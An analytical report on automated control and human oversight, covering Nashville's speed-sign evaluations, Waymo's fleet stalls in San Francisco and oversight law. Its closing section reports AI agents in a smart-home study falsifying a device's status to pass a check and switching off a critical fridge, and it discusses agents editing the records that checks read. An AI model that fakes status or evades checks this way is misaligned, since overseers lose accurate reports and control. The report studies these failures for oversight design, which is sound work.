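The paper does not show the calculation behind its 26% figure, which appears to be the 14% fall plus the 12% rise. The total number of crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by 5% to 6%.

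There is a reasonable argument for combining the two changes. If crashes near active signs had also risen by 12%, there would have been 20.7 a month. The actual figure, 15.8, is 24% lower. Crashes did rise on nearby roads, by about 19% on Interstate 65 south of Nashville and about 9% on Interstate 40 to the east, according to Castro and Barbour. The argument still assumes that crashes in slow traffic would have grown at the same rate as crashes on a clear road.

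It also depends on the researchers having sorted the earlier year's crashes correctly, which in turn depends on the old radar. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) compared that radar with speeds from vehicles' own location data. The old units often read much too high or too low, particularly near Nashville and Murfreesboro, while the units installed from March 2023 closely matched the location data. If about three crashes a month in the earlier year were in the wrong row, correcting them would leave roughly 15.4 and 26.6 crashes a month in the two rows, almost the same as the year after. A sorting error that small could therefore produce the whole effect, though nobody has shown that it happened.

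The fall in crashes near active signs, from about 221 in the first year to about 190 in the second, could also be due to chance. If crashes happen independently, a difference of up to about 40 between two such years would not be unusual. The evidence for the combined figure of 24% is a little stronger, with a 95% range from about 2% to 41%.

None of this isolates the effect of the learned program, which ran the signs for only the last 104 of the 366 days. The researchers pooled its data with the rule-based program's to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects. The 26% is therefore at best an estimate of the signs' effect, mostly under fixed rules.

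### The state's figures for the learned program

The state's July 2025 report separates the phases. Castro and Barbour compare each one with the average for the same months in earlier years.

| | Signs introduced, June–Sept 2023 | Rule-based decision system, Sept 2023–Feb 2024 | Learned program, March–Dec 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary crashes | 448 → 369 (−18%) | 827 → 822 (−1%) | 1,528 → 1,283 (−16%) |
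| Rear-end crashes | 198 → 164 (−17%) | 359 → 359 (0%) | 662 → 510 (−23%) |
| Serious-injury crashes | 6 → 4 | 14 → 17 | 27 → 30 |
| Fatal crashes | 2 → 1 | 5 → 3 | 9 → 8 |
| Cost of crashes | −30% | −18% | +14% |
| Westbound travel time | +3% | +2% | +7% |

The improvement between the last two columns may not be due to the learned program. Primary crashes fell by even more in the first phase, before the learned program set any signs. Something other than the choice of program must have made a large difference between phases, and it could have done so again in 2024. The state also installed lane-closure signs with the speed signs, and according to the report, the results mostly reflect their combined effect.

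Primary crashes fell by 16%, which is too much to be ordinary random variation. With counts this size, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 10% to 21%. Rear-end crashes fell most, as one would expect if drivers were slowing before they reached a queue.

The serious injuries are much harder to interpret. A rise from 27 to 30 is compatible with anything from a 29% fall to a 74% rise in the underlying risk. The road has about 31 serious-injury crashes a year, so researchers would need roughly eleven years of data before the change and another eleven after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall. The figures therefore don't show whether the learned program made serious crashes more common.

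*Evaluating Safety Effects of Variable Speed Limit System* (Pu et al., 2017) is a larger study that gives a firmer estimate of the effect of such signs in general. It analysed 9,787 crashes over six years on Interstate 5 in Washington state, where the signs have operated since 2010. It estimated that they reduced crashes by 29%, with a standard deviation of 5%, so two standard deviations either side gives a range of about 19% to 39%. This supports variable speed limits as a safety measure but doesn't show whether a learned policy sets them better.

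Castro and Barbour attribute the 14% rise in crash costs mainly to serious injuries, but their figures don't support this. They value a serious injury at about $1.25 million and a death at $13.2 million. Three more serious-injury crashes and one fewer fatal crash should therefore have lowered the cost by about $9 million, yet it rose by $32 million. The cost may be based on the number of victims, while the table counts crashes. If so, a few crashes with several victims could explain the rise.

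The cause of the longer travel times is also hard to identify. The average westbound trip took 23.5 minutes under the learned program, up from 21.9, and average speed fell from 64 to 61 mph. The state's report cites the lower speed as evidence that drivers were complying. But daily traffic grew by 8% between 2022 and 2023, which could have slowed drivers regardless of what the signs showed.

Direct measurements of compliance are also hard to interpret. Gu and Han counted the share of 30-second intervals in which traffic moved within 5 mph of the posted limit. Most of their data come from when the rule-based program was in use, and that program was designed to post roughly the speed at which traffic was already moving. Traffic may therefore have matched the limit because drivers obeyed it or because the program set the limit to match their speed.

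### A later evaluation and its errors

Gu and Han, at the University of Tennessee, evaluated the signs separately with state funding. They used other interstates around Nashville to predict how many crashes Interstate 24 would have had without the signs, then compared the prediction with two years of crash records. This design is better than a before-and-after comparison because it accounts for regional trends and for the fact that a more typical year tends to follow an unusually bad one.

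| Type of crash | Predicted without signs | Recorded | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury | 29.3 | 34 | −18.1% |
| Minor injury | 451.8 | 405 | −10.4% |
| Possible injury | 260.7 | 215 | −17.5% |
| Property damage only | 1,734.3 | 1,669 | −3.8% |

The first row cannot be right. 34 serious-injury crashes would be 16% above the model's prediction of 29.3, not 18.1% below it. The reported change would fit 24 crashes, so the 34 may be a misprint. The numbers are so small that changing one digit reverses whether the signs appear to have prevented serious injuries or caused them.

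Adding up the rows, including the seven fatal crashes, gives 2,330 recorded crashes, about 6% fewer than the 2,479 predicted. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026), a summary of the evaluation, reports that the overall number of crashes fell by 18.1%. That is the doubtful figure for serious injuries, mistakenly applied to all crashes.

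The figures for secondary crashes, which happen in the queue or confusion after an earlier crash, have similar problems. The evaluation's text gives a fall of 13.8%, but its table shows a fall of 18.3%, from 213 in the two years before the signs to 174 in the two years after. In the text, a drop in secondary crashes' share of the total from 7.72% to 6.61% is also described as a benefit of the signs, but both percentages are from before the signs went live. The U.S. Department of Transportation repeats the 13.8% and the drop to 6.61%.

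The yearly counts are more informative:

| Year, July to June | Secondary crashes | All crashes | Average westbound peak trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 116 | 1,502 | 26.1 minutes |
| 2022–23 | 97 | 1,468 | 29.7 minutes |
| 2023–24, signs in use | 78 | 1,503 | 32.5 minutes |
| 2024–25, signs in use | 96 | 1,543 | 31.4 minutes |

Zhang and colleagues reported that secondary crashes halved in the first year, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. The university's definition includes any crash within two miles of an earlier one that crews had not yet cleared, and its count fell by only 20% over nearly the same period. In 2024–25, the only full year of data under the learned program, the university's count was almost back to its level before the signs. This does not show that the learned program did worse, because it is only one year and there was more traffic on the road.

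Peak travel times rose by 3.6 minutes in the year before the signs arrived. They rose by 2.8 minutes in the first year with signs and fell by about a minute in the second. The signs may have slowed traffic, or they may have limited a rise that would have happened anyway. Gu and Han favour the second explanation for travel times, but they also found that congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer. They think cautious sign settings are a likely cause.

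The evaluation covers the signs as a whole and does not assess the learned program. It dates the arrival of the state's AI system to late summer 2025. According to the state's own report, the learned program took control over a year before that.

The two reports also differ widely on value for money. The state estimated a return of $4.98 for every dollar spent, and the university estimated $1.13. The state assumed a longer life for the equipment and a lower discount rate. It also counted fatal crashes, which the university left out because there were too few to support a conclusion. The state valued each fatal crash at $13.2 million, so one more or one fewer a year would change its estimate of the annual safety benefit by almost half.

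### Crashes missing from the databases

All these results depend on crash records. For about five months, the state compared its databases with the crashes visible on roadside cameras between 5:30 a.m. and 10 p.m. The control-room database contained 56% of those crashes, and the database of police reports contained 45%. According to Castro and Barbour, 36% were in neither. The state also could not confirm a few recorded crashes on camera, in some cases because the database had the wrong time or place.

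If a database always holds 56% of crashes, a 10% fall in crashes produces a 10% fall in records, so a constant gap would do little harm to a before-and-after comparison. But the share of crashes that the control room logged rose by 7% after the launch, probably because signs showing a lower speed limit draw attention to trouble on the road. If the number of crashes had stayed the same, this alone would have raised the recorded number by 7%.

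This error makes the signs look worse than they are. The analysis behind the 26% counts a crash only if it caused congestion visible on the radar and was logged in the control-room database. If the share of crashes logged rose by 7%, the almost unchanged total of 42 a month would mean that real crashes fell by about 6%.

The state's figures for the learned phase come from the police database, and the report does not say whether the share of crashes recorded there changed. A drop in that share from 45% to 38% could alone account for the whole 16% fall in primary crashes. There is no evidence of such a drop, and serious crashes are presumably more likely to be recorded than minor ones. Someone could settle the question for the four miles the cameras cover by using them to count crashes over several years.

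Outside researchers also have trouble getting the data. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploy system-wide data integration and conduct a data quality assessment* (2026) notes that consultants and contractors often manage the road's operational data, which has made independent assessment harder. It recommends a central system for sharing data between agencies. Independent access matters here because Zhang and colleagues built the program they assessed, and the company that evaluated the project for the state also helped manage it.

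### What an average hides on a power line

Power meters smooth out short events much as the Nashville radar does. Suppose the street's 100 kW transformer carries 150 kW for one minute and 80 kW for the next four. A meter that stores five-minute averages records 94 kW, so the overload does not appear in its records.

A brief overload like this may do no harm, but an average can still be misleading because the heat in the transformer's windings rises with the square of the current. If the load alternates equally between 150 and 50 kW, the average is 100 kW, but the windings produce 25% more heat than they would at a steady 100 kW. If that continues all evening, the transformer slowly overheats even though its metered average equals its rating.

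The measurement interval can also affect the number of breaches recorded. Breaches in Project EDGE lasted 1.24 minutes on average, while AusNet's flexible exports trial counted only five-minute intervals in which exports averaged more than 0.25 kW above the limit. If a site exceeds its limit by 1 kW for 1.24 minutes and exports exactly its limit for the rest of the interval, it averages 0.248 kW above the limit, and AusNet's trial would not count the breach. Some of the difference between the two trials' breach rates may therefore come from how they measured.

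Even a one-second measurement interval can be too long to show whether voltage stayed within its limit. Six voltage dips led data centres in Virginia to disconnect in 2024, but the dips were so short that together they would have lowered a five-minute average by at most 0.15%. NERC could reconstruct the event only from much faster measurements.

The meter's location also matters, because a customer's meter does not measure the load on the transformer. SA Power Networks sets its envelopes using models of typical networks. If it used the same models to check for overloads, any error in them would affect both the envelopes and the check, much as the radar's blind spots affected both the Nashville program and its first test. A meter at the transformer would provide a check that does not depend on the models.

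### Finding the source of radio interference

Unlike a household meter, a radio receiver is in the right place to measure the shared limit, but it receives only the sum of all the signals and cannot measure how much each transmitter contributed.

Suppose a satellite earth station receives too much interference from 100 transmitters that contribute equally. Switching one off lowers the total by 1%, or 0.04 decibels, which normal variation in the signals would easily hide. Switching off half of them lowers it by 3 decibels, which is much easier to measure, but no single transmitter is responsible for the problem. If one transmitter instead caused most of the interference, engineers could find it by repeatedly switching off half of the remaining candidates, which takes at most seven rounds for 100 transmitters. Each round cuts off customers, though, and the method fails if the interference comes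 and goes.

A less disruptive method is to calculate the interference using the database that manages the US 3.5 GHz band. The database holds each transmitter's location and permitted power, so it can calculate how much interference each should add at the receiver. But it would use the same model of how radio waves spread that it used to grant the permissions. If that model underestimates every contribution by 3 decibels, the calculation will show that the limit was kept even though the actual interference was twice the calculated level.

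Separate sensors can reveal such an error, but only at their own locations. A sensor on the coast measures the interference at its antenna, while a naval radar some distance offshore receives a different mixture of the same signals. To know whether the limit was kept for the radar, someone has to measure at the radar or estimate how the interference differs between the two locations, which again requires a model.

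## How operators supervise, and what happened when supervision ran short

Nobody can approve every speed shown on the signs near Nashville, so the staff responsible for the road test each software release, limit what it can do and watch the results. A robotaxi instead drives itself and requests help from a person when its software has low confidence in what to do. This works as long as few cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many of Waymo's robotaxis requested help that its staff fell behind, and cars waited at junctions in streets that were already jammed.

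### Testing and watching the Nashville signs

Zhang and colleagues use five installations of the software. Three are at Vanderbilt University, one for development, one for testing, and one that mirrors the live system so that engineers can notice and fix disruptions quickly. The state's transport department has the other two, a demonstration installation and the live system. A new release undergoes a month of open-loop testing at Vanderbilt before the acceptance tests and launch.

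A month is long enough to include many unusual jams. Between 1 January and 20 June 2024, the researchers found 546 jams that were not part of the daily pattern, such as queues behind crashes. That is about 95 a month. But a month rarely includes an ice storm or a regional power cut, so engineers usually release the software without seeing how it handles one.

According to Castro and Barbour, the live system relies on a technician to enter lane closures. Staff can cap the speed a sign shows, but they cannot use the cap to raise it. If faulty radar data make a sign show 30 mph on a clear road, staff would need another way to take over the sign. The software also logs system events, which helps engineers reconstruct what happened.

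On average, the signs react to an unusual jam about eight minutes before the control room records it, and the control room had no record of 209 of the 546 jams. Some staff therefore use the signs as an alarm for the control room as well as a warning to drivers.

The benefit of this alarm has been small so far. Castro and Barbour report that the time taken to detect an incident fell by 7%, which is less than 40 seconds given the control room's average of about nine minutes. Technicians probably did not act on every drop in the posted speeds, since detection should then have become much faster. A drop is weak evidence of a crash because the signs also show lower speeds in every rush hour. Technicians gave positive feedback and said the system made their work more efficient, but only four of them answered the survey.

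Staff also need a good display of what the system is doing. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026), a summary of lessons from the project, reports that even rudimentary dashboards were highly valuable for monitoring. It also advises checking sensors before building a model. In Nashville, the developers had to build their model before all the equipment was in place.

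### Who approves, who overrides and what happens on failure

An operator who disagrees with a suggestion from Grid Mind, the advisory voltage controller for transmission grids, can ignore it and run the grid without the program. This fallback requires the operator to stay practised. Someone who had accepted good suggestions for months would have to solve the hardest cases, the ones in which the program fails, without its help.

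In a mobile network, the controllers that choose link settings act too quickly for a person to approve each change, so staff can only set the permitted range in advance and switch the controller off if it performs badly. A person does have time to approve changes to slower settings, such as antenna tilt. The obvious fallback is a fixed setting that has worked before, which keeps the cell running, though perhaps less efficiently.

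On Australian power lines, a site that loses its connection falls back to a low default limit, which leaves more capacity for other sites. A driverless car's usual safe action is to stop in its lane, which makes the shared problem worse by taking up road space that other vehicles need.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo carries passengers in driverless cars, which share a limited number of remote human assistants. An assistant gives a car guidance, but the car still drives itself. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the company had 70 assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

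A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the software also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the reply. The table combines Waymo's account to the state regulator (2026) with the city's, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

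| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First dark signals detected |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
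| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking the way to another fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about the cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. That is an average of about two stops per car, though KQED describes the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

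More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that crews had retrieved 62 cars by hand, while SFCTA, the county's transport authority, puts the number at 63 or more. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move. The city found at least four such cases and believes its staff left many more unrecorded because they were busy with the emergency.

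Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is good evidence that the software can usually handle a junction without working lights, but weaker evidence that the fleet did little harm, because the count presumably includes any car that blocked a junction for ten minutes before crossing.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city does not claim to know how much of the disruption the cars caused. The power cut would have jammed the streets without them, and the city keeps its records for emergency work rather than research.

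Waymo's hotline for first responders was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, so the blackout strained the city's staff and Waymo's at once. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly. He had also done so on 8 June 2025, after five calls to the hotline produced no effective response.

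Tesla (2026) told the regulator that its own cars completed every ride that day without interruption. Those cars had driver-assistance software and a person behind the wheel. The result therefore shows the advantage of having a human helper for every car, but it is not evidence that Tesla's software would have managed better alone.

### Why the cars asked for confirmation

Waymo's first detailed account of the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says the company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had just begun operating. The checks had worked during smaller power cuts, but Waymo had not yet adapted them to the size of its current fleet.

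The checks make sense for one car, because crossing a junction at the wrong moment could kill someone, while waiting a few seconds for an answer does little harm. In a large fleet, however, each request takes up an assistant's time and lengthens the wait for other cars, just as each charger on a street uses capacity that the others need. A car's software cannot measure this effect from its own request.

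Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Waymo's account supports this. The cars were following instructions to wait, and the company kept the service running for almost an hour after the requests began to pile up. Although Waymo's driving software relies heavily on machine learning, the blackout is mainly evidence about a rule that people chose and the number of staff available to handle the requests.

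Part of the delay was deliberate. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the city's supervisors that the company did not stop at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The utility's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

### Why staffing for average demand fails

A simple queue model shows how a fleet can have plenty of helpers on a normal day and far too few in a blackout. The numbers of cars and helpers below are close to Waymo's, and the other numbers are invented.

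Suppose 3,000 cars each request help once every two hours, and each request takes one minute of an assistant's time. The cars then make 25 requests a minute, so about 25 assistants are busy at any moment. If the requests are independent, the number of busy assistants varies with a standard deviation of √25 = 5. Forty assistants would almost always be enough, and 70 leaves a wide margin.

When requests are independent, larger fleets also need fewer assistants per car. If the fleet doubles to 6,000 cars, the average doubles to 50, but the standard deviation rises only to about 7. The company needs about 71 assistants for the same margin, less than twice as many as before. A manager who looked only at normal days would conclude that each assistant can look after more cars as the fleet grows.

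A blackout causes many cars to request help at the same time. Suppose 800 of the cars are in the area without power, and each drives for 5 minutes before it reaches a signal where it needs confirmation. The 2,200 cars elsewhere keep about 20 assistants busy, which leaves 50 for the blackout area. At first the 800 cars make 160 requests a minute, but those 50 assistants can answer only 50 a minute.

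The queue stops growing once enough cars are standing still, because a waiting car makes no new requests. Let N be the number of cars, T the driving time between requests, W the time from a request to the end of the help, and μ the number of requests that the assistants can complete each minute. Each car makes one request every T + W minutes, so the queue settles when

N ÷ (T + W) = μ

which gives

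W = N ÷ μ − T

With 800 cars, 50 answers a minute and 5 minutes of driving, W is 800/50 − 5 = 11 minutes. At any moment, 550 cars are standing and 250 are moving. More than 450 are already standing after ten minutes.

| Change to the example | Requests completed per minute | Wait, including help | Cars standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 11 minutes | 550 |
| Twice as many assistants for the area | 100 | 3 minutes | 300 |
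| Half as many requests per car | 50 | 6 minutes | 300 |
| One fifth as many requests per car | 31 | 1 minute | 31 |
| Each request takes two minutes | 25 | 27 minutes | 675 |

Halving the requests reduces the number of standing cars as much as doubling the staff, and cutting requests to a fifth removes the queue. The last row shows how a jam can make itself worse. If stopped cars make the junctions more confusing, each request takes longer to answer, and the wait more than doubles.

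The real queue was much shorter than the one in the example, probably because Waymo's cars asked for confirmation less often. They made 1,593 long stops in eleven hours, compared with 3,000 long waits beginning every hour in the example. But the pattern was similar, with few problems visible for several hours before the assistants fell behind.

### Treating the cars as one system

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. If car A is stuck behind car B, an assistant has to help B before A can move, but handling requests in order of arrival can put A first.

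Smith also suspects that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Smith was speculating about Waymo, based on observations elsewhere in the industry. Waymo has since told the city that it uses a form of triage for operational problems, according to SFCTA.

Requests with the same cause often need the same answer. During the blackout, assistants had to confirm repeatedly that a signal was dark. Waymo can now mark a whole region as having a power cut, which informs every car there and reduces the number of requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can respond sooner. In the queue example, marking the region would help far more than hiring a few dozen assistants.

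With a regional setting, many cars receive the same wrong information at once if someone marks the wrong area or power returns to only some junctions. Confirming each junction separately limits a mistake to one car. Even with a regional setting, the cars would still need to check each signal with their own cameras, and someone would have to remove the marking when the power came back.

Engineers grade automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5. A car at level 4 can bring itself to a reasonably safe state without human help, while a car at level 3 may need a person to take over. Smith thinks a car may belong at level 3 if it waits for help by pausing in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not. A car that could always pull over would still lose time in a long queue for help, but it would take up much less of the road.

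### Fireworks and a lost phone signal

Waymo's changes addressed dark signals, but the next large failure had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and the Golden Gate Bridge was closed for the display. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic afterwards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power, and crews had to tow them.

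Many people in the area also lost their mobile phone service. Koopman told the broadcaster that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once even if the connection works. More assistants would shorten the queue but would not help a car that cannot reach them. Such a car needs a rule for what to do alone, much as a battery with no connection needs a default limit.

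The last resort is for someone on the street to move the car. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals, and if that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside microphone. An employee then tries to move the car remotely. If that also fails, the company can release the controls to the firefighters. Two of these steps need a working connection and a free employee, so the override can fail for the same reasons as the car.

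Supervision may have run short in July. In a letter to California's transport secretary, Mayor Daniel Lurie cited reports that manual overrides for public safety "did not work as designed". ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), which quotes the letter, does not give the number of cars involved or the cause.

### Floods, and an earlier decision to stop

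Heavy rain flooded parts of the city on 18 November 2026. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped at about 10:20 a.m. in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street, blocking one of the few lanes still usable. A passenger elsewhere reported that they had spent an hour and a half in a car that had pulled over about ten times, and that they could no longer reach the company's support staff.

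Stopping before deep water is sensible. Human drivers got stuck too, and firefighters rescued two people from cars at another flooded junction that morning. But a driver who stops in a bad place can look around, reverse or wave others past, while a Waymo car may need help from an assistant whom other cars are also calling.

Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November. The company said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped all rides in the region from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storm arrived.

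An early pause works better than a late one because suspending rides does not clear the streets at once. In December 2025, the worst two hours for the city came after the suspension, when cars still had to finish trips and return through the jam. But the company can only pause early for trouble it can predict, such as a storm forecast days ahead, and an earthquake gives almost no warning. Smith also told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping the cars off the road during major events is at most a short-term answer, because some people depend on them to get home or to work.

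### What the city wants and what regulators have done

San Francisco cannot regulate the cars itself, since most of that power belongs to the state. In its February 2026 comments, the city asked state regulators to require every robotaxi company to

- write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, and update the plan as the fleet grows;
- consult local agencies about the plan and rehearse it with them, including on the road if they ask;
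- disclose the number, length and location of stops to local authorities that request them.

The third demand matters for judging the other two. Waymo published the total number of stops during the blackout but not their durations or locations, so the city cannot tell whether most lasted three minutes or thirty, or how many were on routes to hospitals. At a hearing in March, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more staff, according to SFCTA. Cooper would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into the cars' software.

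After the July fireworks, the mayor also demanded a working override and proof that the cars can handle large incidents. Koopman had made a similar argument in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), calling on regulators to require evidence that the cars would cope with an earthquake. Waymo argued in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address, since the company had already identified improvements. The fireworks and the flood weaken that position, because a fix for dark signals would not remove the cause of either.

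The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses Waymo's taxi service, asked the company about the blackout as part of a review of its own rules. The first proposed decision from that review, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), came out in September and covers permits, exemptions, airports and similar administrative matters. It has no section on stalled fleets or emergency planning.

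The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has gone further, but over how individual cars drive rather than the shortage of helpers. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from driving on freeways after cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

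### Legal duties of oversight

During the December blackout, a dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Since 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required manufacturers to monitor their driverless cars continually and to staff a telephone line for emergency services. According to the California Legislature, a remote human operator who knows the situation of all the company's cars on the road must answer within 30 seconds.

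This duty is easier to check than a general promise of adequate supervision, but it covers only calls from emergency officials, and answering a call doesn't by itself move the car. A company could answer every such call within 30 seconds while hundreds of cars waited for an assistant.

Another bill, SB 1246, would require at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three cars in passenger service, according to the California Legislature. It would also require a technician to be on the scene within ten minutes of an accident or a request from first responders. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 assistants on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo reported. In the queue example, the 800 cars in the dark area would have 267 assistants, twice the 133 needed to prevent a queue. The ratio would be expensive on normal days, when most assistants would have nothing to do, and it would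 not have helped the cars that lost their connection in July.

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Whether a controller counts depends on its purpose. A program that sets speed signs to prevent crashes probably would count, while one that charges a car when electricity is cheap probably would not, even if thousands of such chargers could together overload a line.

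The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also remain aware that people tend to trust automated recommendations too much. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

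These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply and road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, but sets no ratio of staff to systems and no maximum response time. An operator could therefore have well-trained staff with a working stop button, yet too few staff when one event affects the whole fleet.

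## Which lessons carry over to more autonomous AI agents

Companies increasingly use language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, as agents that write code, operate other software and work towards a goal over many steps. Experience with speed signs, chargers and robotaxis suggests that these companies should put a simple check between an agent and the systems it acts on, test the agent on live data before letting it act, expect copies of the same agent to make mistakes at the same time, and provide enough human help for the hour when it is most needed. In the field, each of these four lessons depended on conditions that a general agent may not meet.

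| | Nashville speed sign | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible actions** | Five speeds | Any command or message that its tools accept |
| **Main rule** | At most 10 mph above the next sign | Often depends on what the user would want |
| **Information about its supervisors** | None among its five inputs | May appear in instructions, files and messages |
| **Shared limit** | A number that fixed code can check | Sometimes a number, such as a server's capacity, but often a norm, such as not misleading people |

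### What agents may do in control rooms and phone networks

Grid and phone companies already use language-model agents, but with much narrower powers than those in the right-hand column. Smart Energy International (July 2025), in *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform …*, reported that the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, would pilot agents for outage management. In outage management, owners of power stations and lines must request permission to take equipment out of service, and engineers check that the grid can do without it.

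The system is now in daily use. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which supplies the software, writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the agents analyse more than 500 requests a night in under eight minutes. They flag anomalies, answer questions about operating procedures and alert staff to problems with critical outages. They don't switch any equipment, and human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro gives no figure for how often the agents miss a problem.

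Deutsche Telekom lets its RAN Guardian Agent make changes to the network. The agent, live in Germany since November 2025, searches public websites and social media for upcoming events and estimates whether nearby phone masts can handle the crowds. Deutsche Telekom says the agent can then reallocate network resources or adjust the configuration, and that it records what it did. In its first month, it triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets without waiting for a person.

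Deutsche Telekom reports that a language-model agent checked 611 mobile sites during the 2026 Carnival season, and that only five reached peak load. This is field evidence that such an agent can change a live network, though the test was fairly easy. The company does not report how many of the agent's changes were wrong or what would have happened without them. It planned to release a broader system, MINDR, later in 2026, with several agents that diagnose and repair faults across the whole network.

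### A check between the agent and the equipment

The mask on the Nashville signs works because someone could list every action and write the rule in one line. It tests only the proposed speed, so it would work equally well if a language-model agent chose the speeds. The lesson carries over to any agent whose output is a setting on known equipment.

This lesson also carries over, with more effort, to proposals that engineers can test by calculation. In *GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025), language-model agents interpret requests about a power grid but leave the arithmetic to conventional solvers. (The system is unrelated to Grid Mind, the learned voltage controller.) It gave correct solutions with every language model tested, though only on standard test grids. Khuhro describes a design from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which an agent reruns a contingency analysis on its own recommendation,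 to see whether the grid would survive the loss of a line or generator. For phone networks, *Operator-Controlled 6G* (2026) proposes trying each action on a digital twin, a software model of the network, before applying it to the real one, though such a check is only as accurate as its model.

Harmful actions are much harder to list when an agent has many tools. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, had agents prepare homes for a power cut, manage them during it and restore them afterwards. The agents controlled simulated devices through real home-automation software with more than 90 tools. The instructions for the restoration prohibited restarting the software or deleting anything.

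One agent found that a television's smart plug had not reconnected. It sent a message marking the plug as "online", then used that status as proof that the plug was working. This broke neither prohibition. The researchers could add a ban on false status messages, but they only learned they needed one by reading the agent's record afterwards.

Another agent switched off a fridge that the system had marked as critical. The label was in the data, so fixed code could have blocked the action with a simple rule against switching off critical devices. A short list of prohibitions is therefore still useful, but it does not cover harmful actions its author did not foresee.

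The false status points to another condition that the Nashville guards meet, which is that the speed-sign policy cannot edit the radar data or the rules the guards apply. If an agent can edit the records that a check reads, it can pass the check without keeping the limit. Engineers can often prevent this by giving the agent read-only access to measurements, or by taking them with separate equipment, as the conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet does.

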